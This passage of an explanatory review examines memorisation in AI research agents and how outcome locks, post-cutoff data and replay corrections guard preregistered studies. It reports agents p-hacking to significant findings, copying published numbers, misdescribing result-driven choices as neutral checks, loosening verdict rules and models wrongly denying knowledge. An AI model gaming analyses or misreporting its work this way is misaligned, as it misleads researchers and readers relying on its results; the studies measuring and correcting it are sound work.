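To check, the researchers gave the model the reference and the claim for each study, but not the data. They asked whether it knew the paper, what the paper had found, the direction of the effect, and the main test statistic, and told it not to guess. They converted the answers to Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and planned to flag any study for which the answer was within 0.05 of the published value.

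The model reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers. None of its answers came within 0.05 of the published effect, or even within 0.20, so the researchers excluded no studies and their main results did not change. The model's reanalyses had reached the original conclusion in 80% of the studies that gave a usable estimate, and had come within 0.05 of the original effect in 24%.

This is good evidence that the model wasn't copying effect sizes from memory, but much weaker evidence that it would be suited to writing a preregistration of the same studies. The probe asked for the direction of each effect, but Holtdirk and colleagues report only whether the size matched. An analyst who remembers that an association was positive and significant already has direct knowledge of it, even if she has forgotten the number. Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure could help a model interpret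 the question or write suitable code even if it can't recall the effect.

For 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the model's estimates with earlier reanalyses by human analysts. The model's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the original effects but only 0.11 with the average human estimates. This difference need not be a sign of memory, because the figures come from the full reanalyses, in which the model had the data and the article, and not from the memory probe. Holtdirk and colleagues think the article explains the difference, because their prompt told the model to follow the methods section, while the human analysts could pursue any analysis they thought defensible. The results printed in the article could also have influenced the model, although the prompt forbade copying them and the researchers found no sign of copying when they read the model's reasoning.

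The human estimates also account for part of the gap. Holtdirk and colleagues regressed the original effects and the human estimates separately on the model's estimates, and the slopes had standard errors of 0.21 and 0.52, respectively. Both regressions use the same predictor and the same 82 studies, so the human estimates must have scattered about 2.5 times as widely around their line as the original effects did around theirs. With equal scatter and the same slopes, the correlation with the human estimates would have been about 0.27. The sample is also small, and the approximate 95% intervals for the two correlations overlap slightly (0.27 to 0.62 for the original effects, −0.11 to 0.32 for the human estimates).

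When the model had the data and only the article's abstract, it came within 0.05 of the original effect in 22% of studies, compared with 24% when it had the full text. Removing the methods section should have made more difference if the model had been relying on it. Holtdirk and colleagues infer that the claim and the structure of the data are enough to lead the model to one plausible analysis. They may be right, but the result also makes memory harder to dismiss, because a model that had learned the usual methods for these datasets in training would do just as well without the full text. Repeating the test on studies published after the cut-off would help to separate the two explanations.

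### Identifying a study from its files

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) collected the data and code behind 54 social science papers, removed titles, authors' names and other identifying details, and had two agents rerun the analyses. To test whether the agents recognized the papers, the researchers also asked each agent to name the paper's title, authors, journal and year.

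Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, gave the exact title for 18.5% of the papers, the right authors for 20.4%, the right journal for 27.8% and the right year for 48.1%. It got all four right for six papers (11.1%). Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got all four right for none, and answered "unknown" for authors, journal and year for 92.6% of the papers.

Some of Claude Code's correct answers may not have come from memory. An agent can often work out the year from the dates in a survey file, and the journal is easier to guess because many of the papers came from a small group of prominent journals. An exact title is much harder to guess, so the ten correct titles are the best evidence of recognition. Even for those papers, a name may have been left in the files after anonymisation. When Alizadeh and colleagues had an AI agent check the files again, they found several names that their assistants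 had missed.

They conclude that the agents rarely recognised the papers and mostly did the work by running the code. The agents' accuracy supports this, since Claude Code answered 93.3% of questions correctly for papers published before its cut-off and 96.2% for later ones, and Codex showed no real difference either. But the agents had the papers' original code, so they had little need to rely on memory. An agent writing a plan has no such code and has to make the choices that memory could influence.

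Tests on anonymised files also underestimate what a planning agent could retrieve. Researchers will normally tell such an agent that the data come from NHANES or the Wisconsin study, and the name may bring up material that the columns alone would not. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex on an older set of reproduction tasks, and both answered every question correctly when titles and author names were left in. With these removed, Claude Code fell to 88.9% and Codex to 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had been retrieving or inferring answers from the titles and names. The removal may also have broken some of the code, since Codex failed to finish 16.7% of the tasks afterwards and none before.

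In a separate experiment in the same study, agents sometimes reported a published result for an analysis they could not have run. Ten of the questions could not be answered from the files because the necessary data were missing, and both agents correctly reported this every time when they had only the files. When the researchers also supplied the published paper, accuracy on these questions fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the number from the paper. Ten questions is a small sample, and a paper supplied to the agent is a stronger prompt than whatever the model retains from training.

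### Benchmarks that models have already seen

Much of research agents' work is machine-learning research, where the data are often a public benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark consists of 500 problems taken from issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects, and a model has to write code that fixes each one. The original fixes and the discussions around them are public.

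In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended replacing it. According to the Chinese edition, *為何 SWE-bench Verified 不再衡量頂尖編碼能力* (2026), OpenAI audited the benchmark because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark explained the slow progress. It examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

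The two faults push scores in opposite directions. If a test rejects most correct solutions, though, a model that passes it may have known the details of the original fix. Replacing the benchmark did not solve the problem of faulty tests. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken.

OpenAI compares training on a benchmark to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. The students may not memorize the answers, but they would still have an advantage. A model can likewise be influenced by data it cannot recall. This can inflate a benchmark score, but it causes a slightly different problem for a preregistered study. Suppose an agent registers the prediction that one debugging strategy will beat another on SWE-bench Verified. It may have learned from published comparisons which strategy wins on these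 500 problems, and the registered test would then confirm a result it had already learned. None of the probes described so far would detect this, because they test for knowledge of rows, effect sizes or a paper's identity, not for general knowledge about methods.

### Missed memories and lucky guesses

A test can miss memorised data because of how the model is prompted. When Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 in ordinary conversation for the column names of a credit dataset from the company FICO, it answered that it had never seen the data and so could not give them. When they first showed it examples from other datasets, it produced the names. They therefore treat passing a test as strong evidence of memorisation, but failing one as only weak evidence against it.

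A negative answer from a probe is weak evidence that a model has not seen a result, unless the probe detects most exposures. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has seen a result, and the probe flags 20% of the results the model has seen and 5% of those it has not. A positive answer raises the probability of exposure to 80%, but a negative answer lowers it only to about 46%. Researchers seldom know these error rates in practice.

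False alarms usually come from lucky guesses. Suppose the true effects in a set of 180 studies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model with no information about them answers 0.5 every time. Eighteen of its answers will fall within 0.05 of the truth and 72 within 0.20. Holtdirk and colleagues reduced this risk by forbidding guesses, but the instruction may also have hidden weak recall that a best guess could have revealed. It would be more informative to ask for a guess every time and compare the number of hits with that of a model that can't have seen the papers.

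Asking a model who wrote a paper is also a poor test of whether it remembers the paper, because it can guess. It may answer "Li" or "Wang" and be right because the surnames are common. It may also name most of a team correctly because the same people wrote a well-known earlier paper on the topic. Asking for details of the findings that nobody could infer from the title is a better test.

Researchers can count false alarms by testing a model on material from after its training cut-off. If the output of a model released in October identifies a paper published in December as one it has seen, that result is false, and the model's other reports of recognition become less credible. This test requires the right dates. A paper may have circulated as a preprint months before publication, so Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their comparison using preprint dates. Developers may also state the cut-off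 wrongly, or researchers may look up the wrong one.

### What models report about their own training

The studies above give little reason to trust a model's own account of what it has seen, so asking the model is a poor substitute for these tests. GPT-4's answer about the FICO data was falsely reassuring, because it denied knowledge that better prompting brought out. Claude Opus 4.7 may have overstated its knowledge when it reported knowing 14 papers but gave no effect size close to a published one, although people also remember papers without remembering the numbers in them.

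Models also differ in how readily they answer. In the recognition test, Claude Code offered a title for nearly every paper and was wrong about 75.9% of them, while Codex mostly answered "unknown". Claude Code probably recognised more papers, but some of the difference may be because it was more willing to guess. A researcher who relied on self-reports could wrongly conclude that a cautious model doesn't know a paper.

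A model's report about its training is generated text, like the rest of its output, and the user usually has nothing to check it against. A human author's declaration of which data she has seen can also be wrong, but readers can at least compare it with her earlier publications.

### Watermarks and planted material

In membership inference, a more technical approach, the researcher tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data, for instance by checking whether the model assigns the text a suspiciously high probability. Bordt and colleagues point out that such methods generally assume access to those probabilities or the ability to retrain the model. Someone using a commercial model through a chat window has neither.

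Developers who cooperate can make it easier to find out what a model has seen. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments while training a single small language model with 1.5 billion weights. In one, they converted the training text to numbers, added a known pattern of random noise to some of it, and later tested the model for traces of that pattern. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, the test detected marked text more often than chance, and it worked best for text seen late in training. An archive could in principle have its data marked this way, but only before training and with the developer's help.

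The same training run shows how much repetition it takes for material to have a lasting effect on the model. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted benchmark questions with their correct answers in the training text. Questions that appeared four times raised the model's score by about one percentage point, and questions that appeared 144 times raised it by 19. The model had forgotten much of what it saw only a few times. In another experiment, they planted facts about invented people and things and kept adjusting how often these appeared. By the end, the model could answer 25% of the questions about them.

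These numbers suggest that a model may remember little of an obscure paper on the Wisconsin data that it saw once in training, but a good deal about an NHANES association that hundreds of papers repeat. But the numbers come from one small model, and Bordt and colleagues and Silvestri and colleagues both found stronger signs of memory in larger models. A leading model may therefore need far fewer exposures to remember a finding.

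In one of the ten experiments, the model completed 74.4% of a set of test sequences word for word, although none of them had appeared in that exact form in its training text. Perfect completion of a file's rows is therefore not quite proof that a model has seen that file. This hardly matters for a preregistration plan, because an agent that can reproduce the data has the same advantage however it acquired them.

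A developer could also use planted material to measure directly how a study's reported result influences a model's analysis plans. The developer would train two copies of a model on text that differed only in the reported result of an invented study, positive in one and null in the other, and ask both to plan an analysis of the same invented dataset. If the plans differed systematically in their hypotheses, outcomes or control variables, the reported result must have caused the difference, even if neither copy could recall the study. Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments suggest that such training is affordable for small models, but they tested what the model could answer, not how it would plan a study.

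## What locking the outcome data prevents in a research agent, and what it does not

An outcome lock keeps the outcome values from the analyst until the plan is registered. In the NHANES study of vitamin D and depression, an agent under this lock would write its plan using the codebook, the vitamin D measurements and the control variables. It would get the depression scores only after a researcher had registered its plan and code.

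### Two routes from the data to the plan

Without a lock on the outcome data, the agent can open the file, run a few regressions and then write its analysis plan around the one that worked. The lock prevents this as long as the agent can't get the outcome values anywhere else. For a public dataset such as NHANES, which anyone can download, researchers also have to restrict the agent's internet access.

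Results can also reach the plan through the model's weights if its training text included the data file or papers about the data. Locking the data after training does not prevent this. If an agent read the same papers through a search engine while planning, its log would show which ones, but no log shows what an agent draws from its weights.

Human analysts read papers too, but a researcher can usually find a colleague who hasn't read the relevant ones. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so starting a new session clears the conversation but not what the model learned in training.

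### Twenty outcomes, five of them already published

The dataset with 20 independent outcomes and no true effects shows how much each route matters. Suppose five earlier papers each tested one of these outcomes, and the agent's model has learned all five results. To get a significant result, the agent registers the outcome with the smallest of the five p-values.

| Analyst | Outcome registered | False-positive rate |
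|---|---|---|
| Behind a lock, knows no results | Any of the 20 | 5% |
| Behind a lock, knows five published results | The best of the five | 23% |
| No lock | The best of the 20 | 64% |

The middle figure is the chance that at least one of the five published tests was significant, 1 − 0.95⁵. The lock removes about 70% of the excess over 5%. With ten published outcomes the informed agent's rate would be 40%, and with all 20 it would be 64%, which the lock would not lower at all.

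The 23% rate applies if the agent remembers the results correctly and repeats the published tests on the same people. If it correctly recalled the best of the five only half the time, and otherwise picked an outcome at random, the rate would be about 14%. The rate would rise to 26% if the agent registered one of the other 15 outcomes whenever it knew that all five published tests had failed. If the papers had used an earlier NHANES round, their chance findings would not carry over to a new sample, and the rate would be 5% again.

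A more doubtful assumption is that the five papers would have been published whatever they found. If researchers had instead tested all 20 outcomes and published only the significant results, an agent that had learned those results would know of a significant outcome whenever there was one. Its false-positive rate would then be 64%, even with the outcome data locked. If all five papers reported significant results, a registered test of any of those five outcomes would be certain to give a significant result. Five or more false positives among 20 outcomes would occur in only about one in 400 datasets, but a survey with 700 variables gives researchers many more chances to find five.

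The five papers may also have been p-hacked, and locking the file now can't undo choices that other people made after seeing the outcomes. If each paper had a 60% chance of reporting a false positive, roughly the rate that Simmons and colleagues found when they simulated p-hacking, an agent that copied the most successful analysis would get a false positive about 99% of the time.

### What agents do with an open file

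Measuring the effect of the lock alone requires data that could not have been in any model's training data. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary randomised trial of an employment programme. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured 6 and 12 months after the programme. The programme had no effect on any outcome.

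The researchers gave each agent the data and a codebook and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. They counted how often the reported p-value was 0.05 or less:

| Agent | Significant findings |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

If the 18 outcome measurements were independent, an agent that tested each one once and reported the best result would report a significant result about 60% of the time. Three of the four agents reported significant results more often than that, so they had evidently also searched over other choices, such as subgroups and control variables.

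In a companion simulation, Gunsilius and colleagues took the programs that GPT-6-Luna had written and ran them on new datasets with no effects. The programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, so the agents' code was not causing the excess false positives. A locked agent should have a similar false-positive rate on the original data, because it has to choose its program without knowing which outcome looks favourable in that sample. For GPT-6-Luna, the lock would therefore reduce the rate from 98% to about 5%.

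These agents were under some pressure to find something, though it was fairly mild because the prompt also told them to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. An agent asked a narrower question might still search less. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that Gunsilius and colleagues cite, addresses the effect of prompts.

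Many of the agents corrected for multiple tests somewhere in their reports. GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models did so for nearly all their significant findings, and typically counted more than 300 tests. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the finding. Depending on the agent, 31% to 85% of the reports on significant findings opened without any concrete reason to doubt the finding.

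### Replaying the agent to correct its p-value

If an agent has already searched an open file, a lock comes too late. Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that no one could apply to a human analyst, because it requires returning the analyst to the state she was in before she saw the data. They restart the agent many times on different samples, and compare how often it selects its original analysis when the result is favourable with how often it selects that analysis overall. They call the ratio the selection multiplier, λ:

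λ(p) = P(agent selects the analysis | its p-value is at most p) / P(agent selects the analysis).

The corrected p-value is p × λ(p). In one of their examples, an agent must report one of two analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's p-value. If there is no effect, the agent picks the first analysis 50% of the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when its p-value is 0.05 or less. The multiplier λ(0.05) is the ratio of these two rates, 1.95, so a reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975. This is also the false-positive rate of a 5% test when the agent picks the first analysis.

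With a real agent, the procedure has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset, and the researcher keeps its code and its p-value.
2. The researcher draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs the saved code on each. Samples in which the p-value is no larger than the original one are favourable.
3. A fresh session of the agent, with the same prompt, analyses each of a set of favourable and unfavourable samples from the beginning.
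4. Each session describes the analysis it chose, and then compares it with the original to judge whether the two use the same statistical model to test the same hypothesis.

If the agent chooses the original analysis again in a share a₁ of the favourable samples and a share a₀ of the others, the corrected p-value is

p a₁ / (p a₁ + (1 − p) a₀).

When a₁ and a₀ are equal, the formula returns the original p-value. The more the agent favours the analysis when it looks good, the larger the correction.

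With 640 replays per dataset, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate on the simulated trials from 98% to 5.1%. Gunsilius and colleagues also tested it on real data from three published economics experiments, after shuffling the treatment or inventing one so that it could have no effect. There, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%.

The correction reduces statistical power. When the researchers set the programme's true effect on employment at 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected it in 78.8% of datasets, while the corrected test gave a significant result in 49.5%. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99.0% and 87.9%. A researcher who already knows which outcome matters would therefore do better to register it and lock the file. Gunsilius and colleagues agree that a fully specified analysis would avoid the problem, but they want to keep the flexibility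 that makes agents useful.

The method also needs the agent to choose the original analysis reasonably often. In 19 of 99 simulated datasets, the agent did not choose it in any replay, so the method could not give an estimate. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the agent describes its work accurately and that its tendency to favour good results is similar in small samples and in the full data.

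### The minimum-wage data

Gunsilius and colleagues then applied the method to one of the best-known datasets in economics. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in 1992, and David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania before and after the change. In their 1994 paper, they used a difference-in-differences design, which compared the change in employment in New Jersey with the change in Pennsylvania. They estimated that the increase had raised employment by 2.30 full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.055.

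GPT-6-Luna received the data, a description of the question and the design, and a request for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. It counted full-time-equivalent workers, excluding managers, controlled for restaurant chain, and reported an increase of 2.97 workers (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger's main analysis was very similar, but it included managers, also controlled for company ownership, used a different standard error, and left out restaurants with incomplete data.

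The researchers replayed the agent on 3,000 random samples of 150 restaurants. It chose its original analysis in 12.6% of the favourable samples and 7.2% of the others. The multiplier was 1.72, with a corrected p-value of 0.043. The upper bound on that p-value, which allows for the limited number of replays, was 0.052, so the finding was no longer significant by the researchers' test.

The replays also show which choices the agent adjusted. It could measure employment in four main ways and include or leave out the controls for chain. It chose each of these options at least twice as often when it gave the smallest p-value, and one of them 12.6 times as often. Its reported p-values clustered just below 0.05. Yet GPT-6.1-Sol judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound. A referee who assessed each analysis on its merits would have found almost nothing wrong, because the problem was how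 the agent chose among sound analyses.

GPT-6.1-Sol behaved much like GPT-6-Luna when it analysed the data itself, with a multiplier of 1.98 and a corrected p-value of 0.053. It counted 26 specifications it had tried, and its own correction for them raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. That count is a poor basis for a correction because it depends on what the agent happened to find in the data. In replays on other samples, the count ranged from 6 to 194.

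Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1. Gunsilius and colleagues report one reason from its log for the full dataset. After looking at about 30 results, it declined to lead with the one with the smallest p-value because that would exaggerate the evidence. It was less restrained on the simulated trials, where 74% of its findings were false positives.

An agent's explanation can also be misleading. In another application, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data from 46 countries on immigration and support for government welfare programmes. It ran the same regression on six outcomes and called this a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". The replays gave a multiplier of 2.42 and raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, which was still significant.

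### When the agent's choice comes from memory

A replay clears the agent's conversation and gives it a new sample, but leaves its weights unchanged. Suppose an agent learned from a paper in its training data that one of the 20 outcomes had a p-value of 0.03 in this file. It may choose that outcome in every replay, whatever the sample shows. Then a₁ and a₀ are both 1, the multiplier is 1, and the corrected p-value is still 0.03. If the agent had instead found the outcome by testing all 20 in the open file, the correction would raise the p-value to 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 0.46. In both cases the agent chose the outcome because of its p-value in these data, but the replays detect this only when it made the choice from the file. In the example with five published outcomes, the correction would leave the false-positive rate at 23%.

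A partial memory would weaken the correction. If an agent recalled the paper in half its sessions and tested all 20 outcomes in the others, the correction would raise its p-value only from 0.03 to 0.05, a multiplier of about 1.7 that a reader could easily take for mild selection.

Gunsilius and colleagues do not set out this calculation, but it follows from how their method works. Their guarantee treats the model as fixed and requires the prompt and other context to be independent of the data. A model trained on papers about a dataset is not independent of that dataset. To capture this dependence, the replays would need a different model for each sample, trained on the papers researchers would have published if they had seen that sample instead.

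To limit what the agents could remember about the three economics experiments, Gunsilius and colleagues avoided famous studies, renamed the variables, changed the dates and removed anything that could identify the papers. They then searched the logs of 24,542 sessions for the papers' authors and titles and found no matches. An agent can use a result without naming its source, so the search doesn't rule out that some agents relied on memory. But a remembered effect would have been little use to them, because the researchers had replaced the real treatment assignment.

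The minimum-wage data are a harder case. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs. To test whether recognising the paper explained why the multiplier was close to 1, Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the dataset by changing names, years and variable scales, then reran the replays. The multiplier was 1.01, still not significantly different from 1.

This suggests that recognising the paper was not what kept Claude from favouring significant results. It is weaker evidence about where Claude's choice of analysis came from, because one would expect a multiplier near 1 whether Claude worked out the same sensible analysis each time or remembered one. Comparing the analyses Claude chose with and without the disguise would be more informative. If Claude moved away from Card and Krueger's specification when it could no longer recognise the data, memory would be the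 likely reason it had chosen that specification.

GPT-6-Luna's choices are ambiguous in the same way. It excluded managers from its employment measure in 39% of the replays in which another measure would have given a smaller p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues interpret this as a default that the agent considered sensible. Card and Krueger used the same measure as a robustness check, so the agent could have learned the default from their paper or from the many later papers that discuss it. The agent could also have arrived at the measure from the codebook, since managers' jobs are less likely to depend on the minimum wage.

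### After the lock opens

After the plan is registered, the agent receives the outcome data and still has to decide what the results mean. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) shows how much freedom this can leave. Claude Code and Codex tested a hypothesis that predicted a negative effect. In one condition, their instructions were to choose, from the analyses they could defend, the result that best matched the hypothesis.

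With the ordinary prompt, Claude Code concluded in 2 of 20 runs that the data supported the hypothesis. With the other prompt, it did so in 18 of 20. The estimates changed much less. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The main change was in the rule the agent used to reach a verdict. Six of the 20 runs with the ordinary prompt required several separate results to agree, compared with two with the other prompt. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the agent's own plan fell from ten to two.

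A lock that controls only when the agent sees the data would not prevent this. The plan also has to state which combination of results will count as support, and somebody has to check that the agent applied that rule. Even a rule fixed in advance can be too lenient. In five runs instead of one, Codex used a rule that would count the result as support if either of two coefficients was significant. If the two tests were independent and neither effect existed, such a rule would nearly double the false-positive rate.

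A lock also works only if somebody can withhold the outcome values. When researchers use a language model to produce the outcomes, for example by labelling texts, they can keep changing the model or its instructions until the labels give the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration cannot protect such analyses.

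Agents can also reach a generous verdict without being told to look for one. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an agent that analysed 84 observations of nut-cracking, with sex, age and help from others as possible predictors. A Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, fitted badly because the counts varied too much. The agent switched to a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation, and found that males cracked nuts at about half the rate of females (p = 0.012). It concluded "Yes", even though age and help were not significant and an ordinary linear regression found no significant effects at all.

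The change of model was reasonable, and the agent could have planned for it by stating how much extra variation would justify the switch. It could also have specified whether one significant predictor out of three would be enough for a "Yes". If the agent had made both decisions while the outcome data were locked, readers would know that the p-value of 0.012 had not influenced either decision.

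## Ways to keep the answer from the model

An outcome lock hides the data file but doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Researchers can choose data, questions or models so that the answer can't be in the weights, or they can try to keep the model from using an answer that may be there. The first approach works better, but it is often impossible with the public datasets researchers most want to use.

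### Data released after the training cut-off

A model can't have learned the chance features of outcome data released after its training text ended. For the vitamin D study, an agent with a training cut-off in early 2024 could therefore use the 2021–2023 round of NHANES, which was released later, even if it has learned chance findings from earlier rounds.

New data protect against luck in the old sample but not against systematic errors such as confounding, which carry over. In the new round, people with poor diets probably still get less vitamin D and are still more often depressed. An agent that has learned that adjusting for food security and diet quality removes the association between vitamin D and depression can leave those controls out and expect to find the association again. The plan should therefore commit the agent to reporting the result both with and without the disputed controls.

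The model's cut-off may be uncertain. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting study, lists one DeepSeek model's cut-off as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. Its main comparison can tolerate such errors because it excludes every question resolved between April 2024 and January 2025, the earliest and latest cut-offs of the nine models tested. A researcher planning a single study can leave a similar margin by using data released several months after the stated cut-off. However, developers may still add newer material in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining.

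Web search can undo all of this, because an agent with open internet access can find a result on the new NHANES round as soon as somebody posts it. Limiting the search to pages published before a certain date only partly helps, because site owners update old pages. It is safer to give the agent a fixed set of documents, such as the codebook and a statistics manual, and keep it offline until the researchers have registered the plan.

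### Questions with unpublished answers

Researchers can also use a question whose answer is known but unpublished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and the open web. They could search freely because the papers' findings were not online.

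The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Both authors also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, which is more useful to know for preregistration. The agents can't have copied these ideas from the original papers, which were unpublished. A plan that resembles a published one is therefore weak evidence that an agent remembered it, since the question and the earlier literature may suggest the same plan.

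Hiding the answer did not make the agents' work confirmatory. The agent working on personas abandoned its planned main finding after an early test gave a null result. The other agent dropped each of its first hypotheses as experiments failed, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector would work. One of the reviewing authors thought the persona results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices". Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misreported experiments, and the agents moved towards negative findings rather than exciting ones. Readers would still need a registered plan to know which tests the agents had chosen before seeing any results.

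This method needs new questions as the papers behind the old ones are published. One of the two papers has since become public, so later models may train on it. The method also depends on researchers who will share unfinished work. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because grading each one took an expert days. With secondary data, an unpublished question offers less protection than it did in their study. Even if nobody has published on vitamin D and a particular sleep problem in NHANES, an agent that has learned how each relates to depression could make a good guess about how they relate to each other.

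### Withholding the paper, the code and the results

If a study is already public, researchers can at least keep its results out of the agent's working files. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* to test whether agents could recover the published results of 48 economics and political science papers from the data and a description of the methods. Human checkers had already reproduced the papers.

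A language model first read each paper and wrote a description of it without the results or conclusions. The researchers checked the descriptions of the tables for stray numerals. They also extracted the results tables and blanked every cell. The agent received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write code to fill in the tables. It could not use the web to fetch the paper or its code, or open files outside its workspace.

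Kohler and colleagues then audited the runs, using a program to check every file path and web address that the agent had used and a second model to review the log. They inspected suspicious runs and repeated any in which the results had leaked to the agent. They also checked for results typed directly into the code instead of calculated from the data. These precautions were necessary because in early versions that gave agents access to the results, the agents often copied them.

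For the three best agents, 85% to 91% of the coefficients had the same sign as the originals. Always guessing a positive sign would have been right 68% of the time. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published values.

The audits could not detect numbers or methods that a model remembered from training. To test for this, Kohler and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex reproduce five papers from the *Economic Journal* published before the models' cut-off of August 2025 and five published after it. They found no significant difference between the two groups, and the agents did slightly better on the later papers. This is mildly reassuring, but an ordinary test comparing five papers with five others has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about two standard deviations. Kohler and colleagues say their test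 doesn't rule out leakage.

They also argue that memory would be hard to exploit, because the agents wrote in Python and none of the original packages used it. That is a good argument about memorised code, but it applies less well to a remembered choice, such as which respondents to exclude, which is equally useful in any programming language. For one of the 48 papers, the description left out the number that stood for the Democratic Party in the data. Claude Code assumed 100, while GPT-5.4, running in the open-source program OpenCode, correctly assumed 200. GPT-5.4 may have explored the files more thoroughly, as it generally did, but remembering the original study would have led to the same answer.

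The methods description has a further drawback for a new confirmatory test, because it contains the variables, exclusions and regression formulas that the original authors chose, possibly after seeing the results. A reproduction is supposed to reuse those choices, but an agent that builds a new plan for the same data from the description would repeat any p-hacking in the original study, even without seeing a result.

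### Disguising the data

Removing the names from a dataset makes it harder, but not impossible, for a model to connect the file with what it learned in training. In Alizadeh and colleagues' recognition test, Claude Code still named some of the anonymised papers, although leftover details may have helped.

Disguising the data also removes information that an analyst needs. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) reports that masking in finance research reduces leakage but can damage the meaning of the text. It also mentions the added cost of running the models.

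In the vitamin D study, the same column names that let the agent apply its legitimate knowledge of nutrition can also lead it to recall the result. If researchers rename the columns V1 to V700, the agent can no longer retrieve the NHANES papers, but it also can't work out that diet affects both vitamin D and mood. If they keep the column names and hide only the survey's name, the agent can choose sensible controls, but "vitamin D" and "depression" may be enough for it to recall the published findings.

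One compromise is for a researcher who knows the subject, but not the results in these data, to choose the control variables and justify them with a causal diagram. The agent then writes the code using disguised column names. It still has to decide how to handle outliers and missing answers, but the disguised names give it little basis for predicting which decision would favour the hypothesis.

Altering the values is less disruptive, because the agent needs the altered file only while planning, and the researchers can run its finished code on the real data. They might shuffle the outcomes, as a data manager does for a blinded human analyst, or change the units so that the model can't match rows it has memorised. But changing the units leaves every correlation intact, so a model could still recognise a pattern. Altering the values also can't stop the model from retrieving a published finding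 based on the wording of the question.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The easiest method is to instruct the model to "use only knowledge available before January 2023". If this worked, researchers could test models' forecasting on thousands of past events whose outcomes may be in the models' training data.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested three models on such instructions. When a question asked directly about something that had changed after the pretended cut-off, such as who was president, the instruction changed the model's answer about 82.5% of the time. The figure was about 70% for words that had acquired new meanings, and about 19.2% when the later event affected the answer without appearing in the question. For example, a model instructed to act as if its knowledge ended in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics would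 take place in 2020. Models often answered 2021, the year to which the Games were postponed because of the pandemic.

Planning an analysis is more like the Olympics question. Researchers ask the agent which controls to include, and the published association may affect its answer even though nobody asked what that association was.

Changing the wording of the instruction helps somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their pretended cut-off before answering and, in some versions, also recall relevant facts with their dates. On questions like the Olympics one, GPT-4o gave the right answer for the pretended date 50.5% of the time with a plain instruction and 66.4% with both additions. Asking it to think step by step reduced the figure to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. The best result for any model was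 71.2%.

Asai and colleagues told Llama 3.3 to pretend that its knowledge ended in or before the year of a historical event, and asked it directly whether the event had ever occurred. Across 900 events, the model should always have answered no, but it did so 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with the best one.

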